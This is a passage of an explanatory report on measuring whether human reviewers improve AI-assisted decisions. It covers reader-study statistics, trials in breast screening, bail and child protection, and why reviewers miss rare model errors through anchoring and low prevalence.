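If one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, a random test set of 200 contains about two cancers, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Designers therefore add cancer cases, perhaps until half of the scans show cancer. In principle, sensitivity and specificity measured on this enriched set can still apply in practice, but overall accuracy does not carry over because it depends on prevalence. For example, if a team has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, both are right on 85% of cases when half of the scans show cancer. At a prevalence of 1%, the model is right on 89.9% of cases and the team on 80.1%.

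An evaluator can correct for that by reweighting the results to the real prevalence, but reweighting can't correct for how enrichment changes the readers' behavior. People who find a cancer in every second scan start to expect cancers and flag scans more readily. In routine use, where nearly every scan is normal, they may search less hard and miss more. Readers also adjust to how often the model is wrong. A reader who finds a model error every few cases stays alert, but one who has seen the model be right 60 times in a row has less reason to check the next output. An enriched study can therefore make human checking look more effective than it will be in routine use.

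Readers also know they are being observed, so they may take extra care over each case, or they may take less care because no patient will suffer. They usually work without phone calls or a growing queue. A test can reproduce some of the pressure with realistic time limits, full-length sessions and a set of cases closer to the true prevalence. Ideally, the evaluator repeats the main comparison in a live pilot, where most cases are routine and the consequences are real.

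### Why both readers and cases count

A reader study uses a sample of the cases that might arrive and a sample of the people who might use the system. For its result to apply to both new patients and new readers, its margin of error has to account for the sampling of cases and readers.

Suppose each of R readers judges each of C cases with and without the AI. The quantity of interest is the average gain in accuracy, and its variance is roughly

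V(readers)/R + V(cases)/C + V(rest)/(R × C).

V(readers) is how much the benefit varies between readers, and V(cases) is how much it varies between cases. V(rest) covers variation specific to a particular reader on a particular case, including inconsistency.

If the standard deviation of the gain is 4 percentage points across readers, 25 across cases and 45 for the remaining variation, a test with five readers and 200 cases gives a variance of 16/5 + 625/200 + 2,025/1,000, or about 8.4, and a standard error of 2.9 points. For a measured gain of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 10.7, so the AI may not help at all. An analyst who ignores the differences between readers gets an interval from 0.6 to 9.4 and concludes that the AI helps. Treating the 1,000 pairs of readings as independent gives an even narrower interval, from 1.8 to 8.2. With only five readers, the correct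 interval should be a little wider than the simple formula gives.

Adding cases cannot make up for having too few readers. With five readers, 2,000 cases reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, and even unlimited cases would leave it at 1.8. Twenty readers who each read 500 cases produce the same 10,000 pairs of readings, but the standard error is 1.5 points. Similarly, when one patient contributes several images, the FDA advises manufacturers to account for the correlation within patients, because otherwise the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

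### Endpoints and sample size

The endpoint is the measure on which the study succeeds or fails. The evaluator has to choose it, along with the analysis and the pass mark, before seeing any results, since almost any study contains some measure on which the AI looks good. For a yes-or-no decision, the endpoints are usually sensitivity and specificity, and the plan should state how much of one the deployer would give up for the other. If readers give a graded score, studies often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It summarises how well readers rank cases, so it can be high even when the decision threshold is badly chosen.

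The pass mark depends on the claim. To show that the team is better than the unaided human, the study needs a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely above zero. To show that the team is no worse than the model, it needs a margin for the acceptable loss. If that margin is 2 points, for example, the whole interval must lie above −2. The average difference alone is not enough for either claim, because the FDA does not generally accept a main analysis that ignores statistical uncertainty. If the study has several endpoints, or makes a claim about a particular group of patients, the plan must account for the increased chance of a false positive and include enough cases in that group.

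The sample size depends on the smallest difference that would matter and the number of decisions the AI is likely to change. A small pilot can provide an estimate of that number.

### A test with 200 cases

Suppose an operator and a model each judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases, and the operator later judges them again with the model's advice. The model is right on 160 and the operator alone on 150. Both are right on 120 and both are wrong on 10. The team's results are as follows.

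| Model | Human alone | Cases | Team right | Team wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **164** | **36** |

The operator alone scores 75%, the model alone 80%, and the two together 82%. With the model's advice, the operator accepts 28 of its 40 corrections but also abandons 12 of the 30 answers that were right when the model was wrong.

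The model is wrong in 40 cases, and the team also gets 12 + 10 = 22 of them wrong, so over-reliance is 55%. The operator rejects 2 + 12 = 14 of the model's 160 right outputs, so under-reliance is about 9%. Together these are all 36 of the team's errors. Goddard and colleagues' count of automation bias leaves out the 10 cases in which the operator would have been wrong anyway, which gives 12 of 30, or 40%.

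Some of those 12 may have nothing to do with the model. If the operator changes 5% of right answers on any second reading, one or two of the 30 would have gone wrong even without the model's advice. A study can check this by having operators reread some cases unaided.

If the operator instead abandons 18 of the 30 and everything else stays the same, the team scores 158, or 79%, which is better than the unaided human but worse than the model. Over-reliance rises to 28 of 40, or 70%. The team would match the model at 16 abandoned answers, because the operator would then correct 14 of the model's wrong answers and override 14 of its correct ones.

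For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of error matter equally, the team beats the model when more than half of the overrides are right. The operator is right in 18 of 32 overrides (56%) in the original version and in 12 of 26 (46%) in the worse version.

Reducing over-reliance does not always improve decisions. If a warning made the operator more sceptical, they might abandon 6 correct answers but adopt only 20 of the 40 corrections. The team would then score 118 + 20 + 24 = 162, two fewer than before, even though the warning had halved the number of correct answers abandoned.

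The team's original 82% is two points above the model's result, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −3.5 to 7.5 points, so these data aren't enough to conclude that the operator adds anything to the model. The team and the model differ in outcome on 32 cases, 18 in the team's favour and 14 in the model's. The data do support a gain of 7 points over the unaided human, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 13.3. The evaluator would need around 3,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead over the model, and the result would still apply only to this one operator.

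### When some outcomes never appear

A reader study requires the evaluator to find the right answer for every case, which is often impossible in live decisions. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. Scoring a loan officer only on approved loans would be misleading, because the officer could improve the score by refusing every doubtful applicant.

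In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues worked out how much a trial can still show despite this. They applied their method to a trial in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score for randomly selected cases. They count a decision as right or wrong according to what would have happened under the lenient option. In lending, the right decisions are to approve people who would repay and refuse people who would not.

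Suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000. Loan officers see the model's recommendation for one group only.

| | Officers alone | Officers with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 660 |
| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 60 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

Lenders can count wrong approvals, and the model's advice reduces them by 10 per 1,000 applicants. They can't count wrong refusals, because refused applicants don't get a loan to repay, but they can still compare the two groups. Let N be the number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan. Random assignment makes N the same in both groups, apart from chance. Officers alone approve 630 of these applicants and wrongly refuse N − 630, while officers with the model approve 660 and wrongly refuse N − 660. The advice therefore prevents 30 wrong refusals whatever N is, which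 brings the total to 40 errors prevented per 1,000 applicants. If a wrong approval does w times the harm of a wrong refusal, the benefit is equivalent to preventing 30 + 10w wrong refusals.

The model alone is harder to judge, because nobody followed it in every case. Where the model and the officers agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. In the group without advice, the model would have refused 60 applicants whom the officers approved. Of these, 35 repaid and 25 defaulted, so the officers made 10 more right decisions than the model. The model would also have approved 90 applicants whom the officers refused, and their outcomes are unknown. Overall, the officers could be anywhere from 100 right decisions ahead of the model, if none of the 90 would have repaid, to 80 behind, if all of them would have.

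The group with advice narrows this range. Suppose the model recommends approval for 730 applicants in each group. With advice, officers approved 690 of these, of whom 638 repaid and 52 defaulted. So between 638 and 678 of any such 730 would repay. Officers without advice approved 595 who repaid, so between 43 and 83 of the 90 they refused would also have repaid. The result for unaided officers therefore lies between 14 fewer errors than the model and 66 more. Advice prevents 40 errors, so the team's result lies between 54 fewer errors than the model and 26 more.

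The bank has learned that the recommendation helps its officers, but it can't tell whether the officers improve on the recommendation. This arithmetic leaves out chance variation, which would widen the range. The range narrows if officers approve more of the applicants in dispute, because the bank then sees how those applicants behave. The same calculation works for a model whose recommendations no officer saw, as long as the bank can compute them for every applicant.

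The method depends on the advice affecting outcomes only through the decision. If officers who see a poor score approve the loan but cut the amount, repayment may change because the loan is smaller, and N is no longer the same in both groups. The comparison is also weaker if officers learn from the recommendations and apply the lesson to applicants without one, because the recommendations then influence decisions in the unaided group too.

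### Counting the cost of oversight

In the 200-case example, the operator reads 200 files and gets four more decisions right than the model, or one more for every 50 files read. A deployer might reasonably ask whether the operator needs to read every file.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *READY or Not* that evaluators report the reliability of the combined human-AI system together with the human review and cost needed to reach it. The framework, developed mostly by researchers at the data company Scale AI, concerns AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps. In the test case, an agent searches a patient's hospital record to answer an audit question, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence. Verdicts at or above a chosen confidence threshold are accepted automatically, and a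 clinician would review the rest.

If c is the share of cases that go through automatically, a the accuracy on those cases and h the reviewers' accuracy on the others, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

A higher threshold sends more cases to review, which costs more. The evaluator uses half of the test cases to look for the lowest threshold that meets a target, then tests that threshold unchanged on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval reaches the target.

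Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agents on 750 audit cases with a reliability target of 76%. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, and no usable threshold met the target short of reviewing every case.

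The separate test on fresh cases mattered. GLM-5.2 appeared to reach 76.2% with review of 10.9% of cases, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across all the targets the researchers tried, only 46% of the chosen thresholds qualified when they aimed exactly at the target on the first half, compared with 95% when they aimed 5 points above it.

A serious weakness of these figures, which the paper acknowledges, is that no clinician reviewed the cases. The paper instead assumes that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received. But cases go to review because the agent was unsure, so they may well be harder than average, and a reviewer who sees the agent's verdict may simply adopt it. The paper therefore also gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. If real reviewers were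 right 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

A deployer could replace the assumption with a measurement by running a reader study on the cases that would go to review, showing reviewers the agent's verdict as they would see it in service. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower confidence limit of the estimate, which reduces the risk of overestimating performance from a small sample of reviewers who happened to do well. Under a test of human involvement like the UK's, the 70% of cases that Sonnet 5 handled without review would still count as solely automated decisions.

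## What trials of human-AI teams have found

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people decide with a model's help, so deployers have evidence of how well such teams perform. Summaries of this work often blur three findings: that the team does better than the human alone, that it does better than the model alone, and that it does better than both. Khosravi and Huo propose the third as the test. An experiment with no model-alone result can show only whether the team does better than the human alone.

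### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine accuracy scores, error rates and quality ratings, it converted each difference to Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

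The human-AI teams did better than the humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever performed better on average in each experiment, the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can hold because a team can do much better than its weaker member and still do worse than its stronger member would alone. In one experiment that the review discusses, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone reached 73%, and people with the AI reached 69%.

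The same experimenters also asked people to identify birds, using the same interface and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so this team was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

A person can correct the AI only on cases that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, which helps to explain the difference. If their errors were independent, only the person would be right in 22% of the bird cases (0.81 × 0.27), and only the AI in 14% (0.19 × 0.73). The person would therefore account for 61% of the cases where only one of them was right. For the hotel reviews, the share is 31%. Someone with no idea when to trust the AI would do better to rely on their own judgment for birds and on the AI's for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

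The pattern held across the whole collection. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37), though still much better than people working alone (g = 0.74).

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the team did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the team did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Most regulated decisions are choices between fixed options, including whether to refuse an application, even if a model helps with the creative task of drafting the refusal letter.

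The average is a poor forecast for any one claims office, because 97.7% of the variation between results reflects something other than sampling error. The gain over unaided humans may also be overestimated, since the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which the AI helped. The comparison with the better partner is slightly unfair to the team, because in a small experiment whichever partner scored higher was probably also a bit lucky. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that a person who catches rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping even if the model is more accurate overall.

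A newer synthesis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests that the result also holds for generative AI. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. As of 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat humans working alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of the human or the AI working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Removing outlying experiments cut the shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed this second comparison, so most of this literature cannot show whether the team did better than the model alone.

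AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The two syntheses also disagree in places. The 2024 synthesis found that explanations from the AI made no detectable difference, but in the newer data people gained more when the AI gave explanations. The newer data also showed teams doing better against both comparators when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat these findings as ideas for experiments, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may also differ in other ways.

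### Breast screening

The largest trials of human-AI teams in routine care are in mammography. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan, so the trials there compare the human-AI team with a team of radiologists.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI. The software sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and helped them detect suspicious findings. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening. That rate is a better test than the number of cancers found, because a more sensitive procedure also finds some cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

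Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 without it (1.42 to 2.15). That is about 82 women against 93, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial allowed a margin of 20%, so the AI procedure narrowly passed as no worse than double reading. The data do not establish that it reduces interval cancers, because they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

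Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Sensitivity was 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) with AI and 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the other group, 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers.

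Finding those extra cancers is useful only if some of them needed treatment. There is reason to think some did, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but did not clearly rise for in-situ cancers, the early kind that raises the most concern about unnecessary treatment. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though the researchers report this difference only descriptively.

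MASAI compares two working procedures and gives good evidence that one or two radiologists with AI can replace two radiologists without it. It cannot isolate how the software affects an individual reader, because the AI procedure also changed how many people read each scan. The trial also had no group whose scans were read by the software alone.

The German PRAIM study was about four times as large, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged scans as normal when its confidence was high, and it raised an alert if a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists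 detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The proportion of women called back for more tests was 2.5% lower in the AI group (interval 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher).

These figures depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to get quickly through the scans tagged as normal, then read the rest in their usual software, which left a higher share of cancers in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to deal with this. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. When the researchers tested the new method on a placebo intervention, they found an effect of only 0.8%, but the interval, from −9.9% to 11.6%, does not rule out a sizeable bias. PRAIM's higher detection rate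 is easier to believe because MASAI, a randomized trial, also found one.

PRAIM also shows what the software and the radiologists each contributed. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. To find those 20, they recalled 1,905 women, or 95 per cancer, compared with about 7 per cancer across the whole AI group. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group (4.9 to 29.9), and recalls would be 15.0% lower (11.2 to 18.6).

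The AI group's results may understate what a human reader can add to scans tagged as normal, because radiologists in that group could see the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal, a rate of 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. This difference is only a hint that the tag makes readers less thorough, because the numbers are small and unadjusted and the radiologists themselves selected the groups. The study also had no data yet on interval cancers, which would show how many cancers both the software and the readers had missed.

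### Diagnosis with language models

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. It treats mammography software, which points to a place on an image, separately from language models. A language model can propose a diagnosis and give reasons for it, but the doctor has to decide which questions to ask.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh and colleagues (2024), is one of the best-known trials of the open-ended kind. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show that the model helped. Yet GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers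 had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, including which tests and treatments to choose. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored 0.9 points below GPT-4 alone, but the confidence interval runs from 9.0 points below to 7.2 above, so the trial was too small to tell whether adding a physician improved on GPT-4 alone.

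Both trials used written cases and expert scoring guides, with no live patients. Whoever writes a case does part of the doctor's job by choosing the relevant facts and putting them into words. That probably favours the model, because the test doesn't require noticing that a patient looks ill or is leaving something out.

### Pretrial release

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or require cash bail. The judge may see the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method for unknown outcomes to 1,891 cases from this court. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected half of the cases.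 The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of the method.

The recommendation influenced the judge's decisions, which matched it in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, a difference of 5.6 points (roughly 1.7 to 9.5). But the researchers found no statistically significant change in the overall error rate, unnecessary bail or wrongful release for any of the three outcomes.

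No one tested the tool alone, so the researchers calculated bounds on how it would have done. The tool was harsher than the judge. Among cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended bail and required bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. Following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary bail and, for new violent crime, more errors overall. For missed court dates, the data support preferring the judge if one considers an unnecessary bail order at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release.

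The results were similar when the researchers compared the tool with the judge who had seen its advice. So the judge with the tool's advice made better decisions than the tool alone, at least in avoiding unnecessary bail, but not detectably better decisions than the judge alone. This is also an exception to the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, where teams tended to beat both partners if the human was the stronger one.

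Results from one judge in one county are a narrow basis for general claims. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a similar experiment in a Colorado county and got a very different result. Teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They spend a few minutes on each family and investigate about 30% of reports. For a random half of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. About 170 workers took part.

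Access to the score reduced later hospital visits for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%, without changing the overall rate of investigation. A broader index of harm fell by 0.06 standard deviations, a small change. Hospital records are a useful outcome because they exist for every child, whether or not anyone investigated the family, and don't depend on the social workers' judgment.

The hospital results call for some caution because they come from children reported in the first year of the trial, a restriction that was not in the original plan, although the main results also hold in the full sample. Grimon and Mills report that the tool halved differences in harm between racial and other groups, but only about 170 children (3.6%) had a record identifying them as Black. The same workers handled families in both trial groups, so carry-over between the groups may have made the measured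 benefit too small.

The likely explanation is that the tool and the workers drew on different information. The score summarised several hundred items, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection. Workers could look up nearly all of this but had little time to. The score did not include the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score paid more attention to what was new in the report and to which adult had custody, rather than simply investigating high-scoring children more often. In Dane County, by contrast, the tool used a short list of facts about age and criminal record that a judge could probably take in without help. The trials can't confirm this explanation because they also differ in other ways, such as having a group of workers decide rather than a single judge.

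To compare the team with the tool alone, Grimon and Mills estimated the best result that automatic decisions could have achieved. The team's results compared favourably with that result, but the estimates are imprecise. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the tool helped the workers, but weaker evidence that the workers improved on the tool.

### Which study can show what

| Evidence | Did the AI help the human? | Did the human help the AI? |
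|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 106 experiments | Yes, on average | Yes where the human was stronger; no where the AI was stronger |
| MASAI, randomised | The AI procedure was no worse on interval cancers, with less reading | Not tested |
| PRAIM, observational | Probably | Modelled only: few extra cancers, many extra recalls |
| Physicians diagnosing with GPT-4, randomised | Not shown | No sign of it |
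| Physicians managing patients with GPT-4, randomised | Yes | Too imprecise to tell |
| Dane County, randomised | Not shown | Yes on unnecessary bail, by calculated bounds |
| Colorado, randomised | Yes | Possibly, by an imprecise estimate |

None of the field studies firmly establishes that a human-AI team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. The clearest example of a team doing so is still the bird experiment, which involved no patients, claimants or defendants. Firm field evidence is lacking partly because a hospital or court will rarely let a model decide alone for the sake of a comparison, so researchers have to estimate how it would perform alone or run it separately on the same cases.

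### When the model has overtaken the operator

Many of these trials tested models that are now old. Both physician trials used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and MASAI used software that the supplier has since updated. Whether a result still applies depends on which comparison it came from.

Suppose the AI in the bird experiment improved from 73% to 95% accuracy while people stayed at 81%. If their errors were independent, only the person would be right in 4% of cases, and only the AI would be right in 18%. The person's share of the cases where only one was right would fall from 61% to 18%. To improve on the AI, people would have to find its few errors without overruling many correct answers. In practice, they would probably have even less to correct, because people and models tend to get some of the same hard cases wrong.

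Evidence that humans improved on an old model is therefore a weak reason to expect them to improve on a much better one. Findings that an AI helped people should remain valid for longer, since better advice gives people more to gain. But people can make little use of good advice, as the physicians who diagnosed cases with GPT-4 did.

A newer version of an AI model can score higher without getting better at flagging the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which they had missed, the proportion barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. These results give a hospital no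 reason to expect fewer missed cancers after upgrading.

Operators can also still contribute when the model improves, if they have relevant information that it lacks. In Colorado, social workers would still know about the new allegation, which a more accurate score based on the same family records would not include. A language model that could read the call notes might remove much of that advantage, even if it used the family's history no better.

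Ben-Michael and colleagues also ran a large language model on the stored Dane County cases and found that it classified defendants less accurately than the judge. A rerun like this cannot show how accurately a judge would decide with the new model's advice, because no judge saw that advice.

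## Why human reviewers miss the model's errors

In many of these trials, operators could have corrected the model's errors but didn't. Researchers have found several causes, and a manager needs to know which one applies. Training might help a reviewer who trusts the model too much, but not one who has two minutes to read a 40-page file.

### The displayed answer comes first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists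 a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread most of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three points. A hospital that tested its readers only on cases the model got right would not learn which of them depended on the model.

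These percentages don't apply directly to a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the readers were responding to a simulated product, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. The comparison is also between different scans, so it doesn't show how the readers would have rated those 12 without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The very experienced readers seem to have resisted the false marks better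 than their counterparts in the mammography experiment, although 30 readings are too few to be sure.

The model can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their first assessment after seeing AI output. Those who changed a rating sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

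A manager may notice anchoring when the provider updates the model. If the model recommended refusing 20% of claims one day and 30% the next, on the same mix of claims, and the reviewers' refusals rose with it, the reviewers are probably taking their answers from the model.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first laboratory test of this by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

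Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They added the mammograms slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work, so those seven were visible to someone looking for them.

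Evans and colleagues could not change the prevalence alone. A clinic also has interruptions and a queue, which may account for part of the gap. But the laboratory experiments, which didn't have those pressures, found a difference in the same direction.

Searchers who seldom find a target become less willing to flag one and give up sooner, and a recent experiment suggests that they also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that inattention was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would not address the main cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to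 reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together. Only one raised detection, and it also increased false alarms.

For a reviewer, the rare target is a wrong output. Finding a wrongly refused benefit claim is more like finding a mistake in a long document than finding a tumour on a scan, so the effect of rarity may differ in size, but there is no obvious reason to think it would disappear.

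### A better model gives less practice

Reviewers get less practice catching a model's errors as the model becomes more accurate. If a model is wrong in 1 case in 20, a reviewer of 200 cases sees about 10 errors. If it is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, the reviewer sees on average one error in every five batches of 200, and 82% of batches contain none.

Suppose reviewers miss 12% of the worse model's errors and 30% of the better model's (rates borrowed from the mammography study), and wrongly overturn 1% of correct outputs.

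| Per 10,000 cases | Model wrong in 1 case in 20 | Model wrong in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 500 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 440 | 7 |
| Errors that reviewers let through | 60 | 3 |
| Right outputs that reviewers overturn | 95 | 100 |
| Wrong final decisions | 155 | 103 |

Review cuts the worse model's errors from 500 to 155 but raises the better model's from 10 to 103, though the better model still produces better final decisions. Reviewers who rarely see an error will probably overturn fewer right outputs too. But overturning more than 7 of the better model's 9,990 right outputs would still make its final decisions worse, unless the errors reviewers catch do far more harm than the ones they add.

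The better model is most dangerous when it fails, because its reviewers are used to seeing few errors. If a faulty update raises its error rate to 1 in 20 overnight, reviewers who still miss 30% of errors will let through 150 errors per 10,000 cases, compared with 60 for reviewers who are used to that rate. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research that gives some support to this worry. People relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and when the tools later gave wrong answers, that reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

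*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) connects the problem to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's earlier observation about industrial automation. An organisation installs a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, so the staff have a harder job than before.

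The manager can't detect this kind of failure from override counts. A perfect reviewer who handles 200 of the better model's cases a day has nothing to override on four days out of five, and on those days their count is the same as that of a reviewer who has stopped reading. The manager can tell the two apart by adding seeded cases, whose answers are already known, to the normal queue, as Evans and colleagues did.

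### Too many files

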